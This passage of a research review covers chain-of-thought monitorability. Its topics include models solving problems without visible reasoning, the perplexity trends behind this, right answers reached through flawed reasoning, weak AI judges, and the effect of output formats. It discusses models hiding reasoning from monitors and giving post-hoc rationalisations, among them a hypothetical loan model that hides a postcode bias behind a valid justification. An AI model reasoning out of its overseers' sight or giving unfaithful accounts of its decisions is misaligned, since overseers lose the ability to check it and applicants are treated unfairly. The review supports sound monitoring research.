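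To see why, take an invented example in which the answer to a question is an arbitrary number that the model can't know. If a clue gives the number as 81, the model can copy it and write anything beforehand. If the clue gives it as the 20th number in the squaring sequence, the four-layer model has to write something like 61, 105, 52 and 14. Anyone who knows the clue can recognise those numbers, even if the model never mentions the clue.

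Part of METR's result is true almost by definition, because if a model has to write out work to use a clue, that work will appear in its output. But the model could have written the work in a form no reader would connect with the clue, and METR found that this hardly ever happened. Models that learned to write from human text apparently do necessary calculations much as a person would.

The result is consistent with the low rates that Chen and colleagues found for simple hints. They checked whether the model acknowledged the hint, while METR only required enough information to infer that the model had used the clue. A chain of thought full of squarings meets METR's standard without acknowledging the clue, so it can be faithful but incomplete.

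METR's finding also depends on which clues a model must reason through in writing, and that varies from model to model. A clue that a model in 2025 could use only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for a later model to use without writing anything.

### What models can do without writing

Researchers can directly measure when a model needs to write its reasoning down by requiring immediate answers, with no chain of thought. They give the model increasingly difficult problems and see how hard the problems can get before it fails.

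The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests on new models before their release. AISI reports the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), with details in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, which is one of several trends that Taylor and colleagues tracked. Some of these trends are moving faster than they had expected.

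AISI measures the difficulty of a mathematics problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the findings by the Chinese news site Phoenix. Models that AISI had tested earlier reached about 6 minutes at most. AISI first estimated Astra's limit in September at about 30 minutes, and warned that this might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

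A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach and abandoning the ones that fail. A model that recognises the right approach immediately may need only a short calculation, and one that remembers a similar problem may need even less. So we can use the 40-minute figure to judge which problems a model can solve without writing its reasoning down, but not how many sequential steps of reasoning it does to solve them.

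### Why the limit moves

How far a model can get in a single pass depends on what it does with each layer as well as how many layers it has. In the squaring example there are only 107 possible remainders. A model that had memorised the result of squaring each of them twice could do two squarings in one layer, and would get twice as far with the same four layers. Training that teaches a model more of these shortcuts will reduce how much it has to write.

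A common measure of how much a model has learned from its first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, is perplexity. Researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The part inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text, and points out that it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

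OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how pretraining, architecture and later training affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. It found that models with lower perplexity were better at this, and that some changes to the architecture also helped. A likely reason for the link with perplexity is that human text often gives a result without the working. A model predicting the next token after "which comes to" can't write the sum out first, so it predicts better if it can work out the result in one pass.

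*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by draganover, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. It argues that every leading developer should publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation can't show that perplexity itself matters, because models with lower perplexity have usually also had more computing power, more parameters and better data. But a reliable correlation may be enough to predict whether the next model will need its chain of thought.

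If the correlation holds, the limit will probably move faster from now on. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured log-perplexity on text from its own codebase, so the acceleration may be weaker for other kinds of text.

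Changing the architecture can raise the limit more directly. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Running four layers three times gives as many sequential steps as 12 layers, without adding any weights. In the squaring example, this model would reach the 12th number, 52, in one pass and would have to write down only that number before answering 81.

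### GPT-6 Astra's shorter chains

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used a new technique, described as looping, that might make its reasoning less visible. OpenAI disputed the report, according to the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company confirmed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it hadn't designed the model to do so and denied that the thinking had moved into a hidden layer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected future models' reasoning to be even harder to follow.

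Pachocki also said that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses this in an essay that appears in Chinese translation as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. He acknowledges that OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a decline in how much its chains reveal, but he finds no evidence that looping caused it. He argues instead that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less down. He points out that Luna, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

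This is a good explanation of why the chains are shorter. If a model drops only its false starts, the remaining steps may be just as faithful as before. But this explanation doesn't fully account for AISI's result, in which Astra solved fairly hard problems without writing down any reasoning. Pachocki's figure suggests that extra depth isn't the main reason either. Most likely, Astra makes better use of its available layers, and it may also have already known some of the problems.

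*Monitoring Monitorability* tested how well readers can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and found that longer chains are usually more informative.

### What this means for faithfulness

None of these measurements tests faithfulness, and Wang, Low and colleagues call theirs an imperfect proxy even for how much a reader can learn from a chain. A model that can answer immediately may still rely on written steps when it is allowed to write them, as the small arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong did. So Astra's 40-minute result shows only that the model could be solving easier problems without relying on its chains.

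Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between incomplete and unfaithful chains applies here too. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down produces a less complete chain, but it may still use the steps it does write. If it writes no steps, there is no chain to be unfaithful.

Failure without a chain is more informative. If a model gets a kind of problem right with a chain and almost never without one, the chain's tokens must be contributing something, and METR's results suggest that the text is usually readable on such problems too. But models might learn to do this necessary work in a less readable form, so researchers also measure how far models can control what they write in their chains. OpenAI found in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at this, but Wang, Low and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can improve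 this control.

A developer who wants to know whether a model needs its chain of thought to solve a type of problem can start by running the model on similar problems with the chain turned off. The result applies only to that model. A successor with lower perplexity may solve the same problems in a single pass and still write a similar chain.

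## How often do right answers come with wrong reasoning?

A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem can make mistakes in it and still get the right answer. Measuring how often this happens requires grading the written steps as well as the answer.

### The four combinations

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, and a careful grader marks each answer as right or wrong and each chain of thought as sound or unsound. A sound chain is one with process correctness. (The numbers are invented.)

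| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 62 | 3 | 65 |
| Unsound reasoning | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In the 18 right answers with unsound reasoning, errors may have cancelled out, a bad method may have happened to work, or the model may have been able to produce the answer without the reasoning. For example, a model asked the price of sending a 4 kg parcel to the courier's island might write "4 × £3 = £11. £11 + £5 = £17." Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel out and £17 is the right price.

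In the three sound chains with wrong answers, the model must have given a different answer from the one it worked out, because if every step is valid and the chain reaches a conclusion, the conclusion is right. We should expect this to be rare.

A benchmark that scores only answers would report 80% accuracy. It would count the 18 lucky answers as successes and treat the three wrong answers that came from sound chains like any other failure. Also reporting the share of sound chains doesn't fix this, because the two percentages don't determine how often a right answer and a sound chain occur together. If a is the share of right answers and s the share of sound chains, the share with both is between max(0, a + s − 1) and min(a, s). With 80% and 65%, that is 45% to 65%, so between 15 and 35 of the 80 right answers could have unsound reasoning.

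*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam. On average, the models answered 62.2% of questions correctly, and their reasoning matched the reference solution 57.9% of the time. These averages are consistent with anywhere from 4.3% to 42.1% of all responses combining a right answer with reasoning that didn't match. Adding a misleading passage to the questions lowered the average for correct answers by 13 percentage points and the average for matching reasoning by 12. This suggests that answers and reasoning tend to fail together, but it doesn't show that they failed in the same responses.

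The percentage also depends on whether it is taken over right answers or over unsound chains. In the invented sample, 18 of the 80 right answers (22.5%) have unsound reasoning, while 18 of the 35 unsound chains (51%) reach a right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from supplied text, found that 49.5% of chains with at least one "unfaithful" step, meaning one the text doesn't support, still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model relied on a memorised fact instead, and sometimes it made an error and corrected it later. Because this figure is a percentage of chains with an unfaithful step, it doesn't measure how many right answers had a faulty step behind them.

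### Faithfulness as a third property

Each of the four groups can contain both faithful and unfaithful chains. An unsound chain is faithful if it did produce the answer. A post-hoc rationalisation with perfect arithmetic belongs with the 62, and a grader can't distinguish it from the chains there that did produce their answers.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much a model uses its chain of thought and whether a reader can get the answer from it. For causal importance, they cut the chain after each token and recorded how far the probability of the final answer was from its value with the full chain. For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the question. The chain counted as sufficient if the second model gave the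 same answer both times. Sufficiency is a looser standard than soundness, since a chain can point a reader to the answer while skipping steps.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without a chain of thought worked about as well.

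Yu and colleagues conclude that on tasks where the chain had almost no causal importance, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started writing. As in earlier experiments that cut chains short, the model may instead have computed the answer anew at each cut. Either way, it didn't need the chain, and rewarding right answers had not made it rely on one.

### Grade-school mathematics in 2022

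In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on answers alone produces worse reasoning than training on the steps. Using the GSM8K word problems, they trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model with rewards for right final answers, and another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

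For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers chose one either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. They trained one reward model on whether the final answers were right and another on human judgements of each step. Annotators then examined 200 right answers from each system and looked for a major mistake in the reasoning. The last column below combines the two before it:

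| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning, among right answers | Right answer but flawed reasoning, among all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Imitating solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Rewards for answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| Imitating solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
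| Imitating solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

The first two systems got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on answers used flawed reasoning for nearly twice as many of its right answers. A benchmark of final answers would not have shown this difference.

The reward model trained only on answers was surprisingly good at identifying sound reasoning. Its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

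The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because annotators evidently disagreed a good deal, even about primary-school arithmetic. The 19.8% is an average across annotators. It would be 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one were enough. The annotators graded only solutions with right answers, so we can't tell how often a wrong answer followed sound reasoning.

### Competition problems and simulation code

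For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or nearly qualified for it, to grade 5,062 proofs written by six models. Some of the problems have a definite final answer, so we can compare the answer with the proof. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

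The judges read the solution that each model presented, not the hidden chain of thought before it, so some of o3's failures may be careless write-ups of better reasoning. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

Something similar happens outside mathematics. In *Solver to System* (2026), models had to decide whether code for scientific simulations was valid. An expert reviewed 20 cases in which a model had correctly called faulty code invalid. Ten of these came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four of its explanations contained incorrect claims. Someone who followed such an explanation might try to fix the wrong part of the program.

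### Requiring a sound chain as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, put both requirements into a single score. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its chain is sound too. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem, C of them have the right answer, and D of those C also have a sound chain. Then

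Pass@K = 1 − C(G − C, K) / C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C with brackets counts selections, as in the formula for faithful@k. With 64 attempts, eight right answers and two sound chains among them, Pass@16 is 91% and CoT-Pass@16 is 44%.

Reinforcement learning on right answers makes a model more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but given enough attempts, the base model often catches up. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were right answers reached through wrong reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On two sets of competition problems, the base model caught up on Pass@K, which checks only the answer. It stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K,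 which also checks the reasoning, even with 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding right answers indirectly favours sound reasoning, as long as sound chains are more likely to produce them. In the invented sample, 95% of sound chains and 51% of unsound ones give right answers, so sound chains would get more reward on average. But the 18 unsound chains that give right answers would also get full reward. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but their judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the chains.

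### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

Models also sometimes reason correctly but give the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems with familiar operators, such as AND, and others with made-up names, such as TARN. Each prompt defined the operator with a table of its outputs for every combination of true and false. The model had to apply the operator several times, using each result as an input to the next step. The researchers call the number of steps the depth.

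At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, it worked through the seven steps correctly in its chain of thought and arrived at "True", but then answered "False". When the researchers showed it the same chains in new conversations and asked for the value computed in the last step, it answered correctly every time. Problems that mixed operators led to 19 errors, 17 of which followed the same pattern.

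The effect is narrow, since GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors at depth 7 and Claude was nearly perfect again from depth 8. Rao and colleagues suggest that seven steps is just long enough to make Claude unreliable at extracting the answer, and that Claude is more careful with longer chains, but they didn't test this. In a separate run on six of the operators, Claude made 34 errors in 300 problems. A prompt that made it write out each table lookup removed them all.

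Rao and colleagues describe these chains as "faithful and correct", but they checked only that the chains were correct. The evidence suggests the chains were not faithful, because if the chain concludes "True" and the model answers "False", at least the final answer didn't follow from what the model had written. These responses also lack trace consistency, so a simple program that compared the last step with the answer would have caught all 31.

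### Who grades the steps?

Checking an answer usually takes one comparison, while checking a chain of reasoning can take an expert a long time, and the expert may still miss a mistake. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements came from one judge overlooking a mistake.

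Researchers therefore often use language models as judges. On 292 proofs from the same collection, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts, about as often as two people agreed. But Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on proofs the models had written themselves, and three judged these less accurately than other models' proofs. Cheaper judges can be much worse, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) abandoned several because they were inaccurate or favoured particular models.

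Results on ordinary proofs may also overstate how well judges detect bad reasoning, because a bad proof often has other signs of error, such as a wrong answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) kept the answers right and damaged only the reasoning. In 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models, each able to solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, graded the results. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the damaged solutions, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%.

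Some of the full marks given to damaged solutions are debatable. In one "circular" solution, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites laws that don't exist and then states that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. But the solution also notes that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer. Likewise, whether a missing step is a flaw depends on how much a grader expects to see. The study's 195 participants did little better than chance on missing steps, although they graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly overall.

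The best evidence that the right answer misleads the judges is a further experiment on four open models. Sun and colleagues took solutions whose flaws a model had missed, and replaced the model's activations for the right answer with those for a wrong one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed, even though the reasoning in the solutions stayed the same.

CoT-Pass@K depends on just this kind of judgement, since it grades only chains with right answers. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the measure by making small edits to 720 correct solutions. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version:

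| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the chain made no measurable difference to any judge. The first two judges reacted sharply to a wrong final answer, but less sharply when the chain contained the same wrong number. These two judges seem mainly to have checked whether the chain and the answer agreed.

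The mid-chain edits may have been too minor. These chains often run to more than 10,000 tokens, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the altered number. A judge could reasonably accept a solution with an error in a side calculation. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 71% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, which is harder to justify.

This weakens Wen and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it, because their judge may have rejected the untrained model's chains for cruder faults than a changed digit, such as missing arguments. Taşaltı and colleagues also found a large gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 on Qwen2.5 models, averaging 19.7 points, but a gap of only 4.1 points on newer models. The gap may be smaller because the newer models reason better, or because their chains contain faults that the judges can't detect.

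Results from other subjects and kinds of proof give similar cause for caution. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) tested models on flawed solutions to medical exam questions, with scores ranging from 5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66% for o3-mini. One problem in *QEDBench* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, required a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the resulting "proofs" zero, while nearly every leading model gave them 0.9 out of 1.

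Grading the steps doesn't test faithfulness either. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, defines faithfulness as whether a chain "genuinely supports its answer", but a rationalisation can also support an answer.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal proofs remove the need for a grader's judgement. The author writes every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier steps. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that used two facts but left out the rule connecting them to the conclusion. Its formal checker rejected the step, but the language models used as judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves.

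Such strictness can reject a well-planned proof over minor errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares some models to a brilliant mathematician who can plan a proof but needs help with the technical details, so its checker repairs minor errors instead of failing the whole proof. People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a program can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

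The checker tests only the proof, so passing the check doesn't show how the model found the result. A model might recall that a theorem is true, or guess it from a pattern, and then search for a proof. That proof would be just as valid as one the model had followed step by step to the conclusion. This hardly matters to a mathematician, since the proof is itself a reason to believe the theorem.

Whether the stated reasoning is the model's actual reasoning matters more when the model had a choice. Suppose a lender's rules allow it to refuse a loan on any of several grounds, and a model produces a formally valid derivation that an applicant fails one of them. The derivation proves that the refusal was permitted. But the model might have looked for a reason to refuse because of the applicant's postcode, and might have approved someone else who failed the same rule.

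## What do required formats and field order do to reasoning?

A program can check a model's answer or its steps more easily if it knows where each part begins and ends. Developers therefore often ask for structured output, which follows a fixed layout. A common choice is JSON, a text format with named fields. For the courier question, the output might be:

`{"reasoning": "3.6 kg rounds up to 4 kg. 4 × £3 = £12. £12 + £5 = £17.", "answer": 17}`

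A schema lists the required fields and what each may contain. Some schemas add further fields, for example for quoted evidence.

### How a program enforces a layout

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding guarantees a valid layout. Once the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, a program works out which tokens the schema allows at that point, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. The decoding procedure picks from what remains. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

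p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · v(x_t)

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, and v is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the schema has only one field, a whole-number answer, and the model has written `{"answer": `. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 60% to "The", which would begin an explanation, 30% to "17" and 10% to "16". The schema allows only digits here, so "17" rises to 75% and "16" to 25%. The output will be valid, but the model can't work out the price before answering.

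### Which field comes first?

Now suppose the schema has both fields, but in the opposite order:

`{"answer": 17, "reasoning": "3.6 kg rounds up to 4 kg. 4 × £3 = £12. £12 + £5 = £17."}`

When the model writes 17, the reasoning doesn't exist yet, so it can't have caused the answer. Generation now follows

p(a, c | q) = p(a | q) · p(c | q, a)

and the arrow in the causal graph runs from the answer to the chain. The reasoning might still describe correctly what the model did silently, but nothing in the layout makes this likely. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59, for instance, was wrong.

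The written steps can influence the answer only if the reasoning field comes before the answer field. Even in that order, the model can still produce an answer that doesn't depend on them.

The order of the reasoning and answer fields can make a large difference to accuracy. Castillo (2024), in *Structured Outputs*, gave GPT-4o a set of reasoning questions with the fields in both orders. Averaged over three runs, the model got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that asking for the conclusion first cancelled the benefit of a structured reasoning template.

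Leaving out the reasoning field can be even worse. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 hard competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o got 17.0% right with a schema that had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised this to 58.7%, slightly above its score with no required format. The text in that field must have contributed to many of GPT-4o's answers, though we can't tell from the scores which steps mattered.

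The other three models performed almost as well without the field. Fan requested the schema in the prompt but didn't enforce it, so these models may have written their working outside the JSON.

The field-order argument assumes that a model writes from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in the tokens they predict with the most confidence, wherever those are. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked for the answer before the reasoning on three sets of problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, fell by up to 67% in relative terms, compared with at most 14% for the diffusion model LLaDA.

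LLaDA filled in the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of its 256 steps, but after about 203 steps on the hardest problems. The answer came first on the page but could be among the last things the model filled in. Even so, LLaDA got only one of the hardest problems right. A third model, Dream, also uses diffusion but was trained from a left-to-right model, and its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell by about 46%.

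### When the model has already thought

Reasoning models can write a long hidden chain of thought before they fill in any field, so the chain can influence both the answer field and the reasoning field, whichever comes first. The reasoning field is then a second account of the reasoning. If it follows the answer, it can't have caused the answer, but it may accurately report the hidden chain that did.

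Lee and colleagues found that requiring an output format changed models' hidden thinking little. Models tended to think at similar length about a question with and without a required format (r = 0.72), and at most about 3% of sentences in their thinking mentioned the format. A user who sees only the JSON can't tell whether its reasoning field matches the hidden thinking.

Answering before explaining doesn't always hurt performance. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) asked models to choose between two images and explain the choice. Qwen2.5 did slightly better when it chose before explaining. The paper suggests that its models had already reasoned implicitly, but standard Qwen2.5 models have no separate thinking phase. Visual comparisons may gain little from written steps.

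### The dispute over accuracy

Most researchers studying required formats have tested whether they make answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate by comparing free text with JSON and two similar formats on five models. With a required JSON schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.0% to 49.3%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at 89%. On classification tasks, JSON often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

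Some of these losses have simple explanations. In another experiment, models had to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it lost the benefit of a chain of thought. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses had parsing errors, which could account for nearly all of its loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses almost always parsed, so its loss on GSM8K is harder to attribute to parsing errors.

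In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a better prompt and an example, and put the reasoning field first. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These differences are small and come from one small model, and Kurt works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation. But the rerun shows that poor prompts caused much of the original loss for that model.

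Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, matched the prompts more carefully and included a reasoning part and an answer part in every format. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with three structured formats, and reported that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Those 48 scenarios were 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two levels of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, the format had an effect in two of the 24, and one of those was an improvement. We would expect about one effect in 24 by chance.

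This is good evidence against a large general loss for GPT-4o, but it can't rule out small ones, especially since the model already scored about 95% on several tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected by the format, while smaller models were more sensitive to it. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues say they measured only the answers and left the reasoning for later work.

### Where the loss comes from

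Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and required JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks and formats, with hidden thinking turned off:

| Model | Free text | Change when the prompt requested a format | Change when the decoder also enforced it |
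|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

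For the top six open models, most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt. The request alone lowered the average from 61.5% to 57.3%, and enforcing the format lowered it further to 55.7%. One likely reason is that models wrote less, since 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free ones. Right answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most, whether the output got shorter or longer.

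GPT-5.4-nano is the main exception. It did well when the prompt only requested a format, but enforcing XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points. In one case, it wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field and never did the calculation.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three much smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed JSON. If we count only the answers that software could have used, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

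In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the outputs were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Neither version had a reasoning field, so the loss can't come from suppressing written steps. Because the errors were so concentrated in one field, the loss looks more like a quirk of this model and schema than a general effect. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this reading. It compared requested and enforced JSON on food orders, and accuracy changed by less than five points for each of its four models.

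The length of the schema matters too. Fan's main test used a 1,774-character schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A control prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose. These are the scores on the 100 hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Short request to think step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
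| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models with capacity to spare can do both. But Haiku's score fell mostly because it ran out of tokens. Nearly half of its JSON responses hit the 2,048-token limit, and with four times that limit it scored 84.0%. With a single reasoning field its score didn't fall, which fits its good results in Lee and colleagues' study. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the theory, because it never hit the limit and raising it hardly helped.

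Sonnet may be more affected by the long schema than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated a test with that schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model, since scores in the other conditions held steady. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

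Fan also examined 81 problems that models had solved in free text but not with the long schema, and classified 30 of the failures as missing reasoning. This finding concerns process correctness, not faithfulness. To test whether a format affects faithfulness, researchers would have to repeat the kinds of intervention described earlier, such as altering a step, in each format. Accuracy can't replace such a test, because a model might score the same in two formats but use its written steps in only one.

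### When a required field helps

A required reasoning field can also make a model reason when it otherwise wouldn't. Lee and colleagues found that 16% of OLMo-3.1-32B's free responses to the logic puzzles were guesses with hardly any reasoning. The structured formats prevented this because the model had to fill in the reasoning field. Nemotron-3-Nano tended to begin its free responses by filling in a table of the solution before it had worked through the clues. With JSON, it worked through the clues in order, and its score rose.

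Ray saw a similar benefit in a smaller test of four models. The models got 26.8% right with only an enforced answer field and 36.5% with a rationale field as well. In these cases, the format probably made the answers depend more on the written steps, which would improve faithfulness as well as accuracy. But some of the added text may have been filler around answers the models would have given anyway.

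### Reason first, format afterwards

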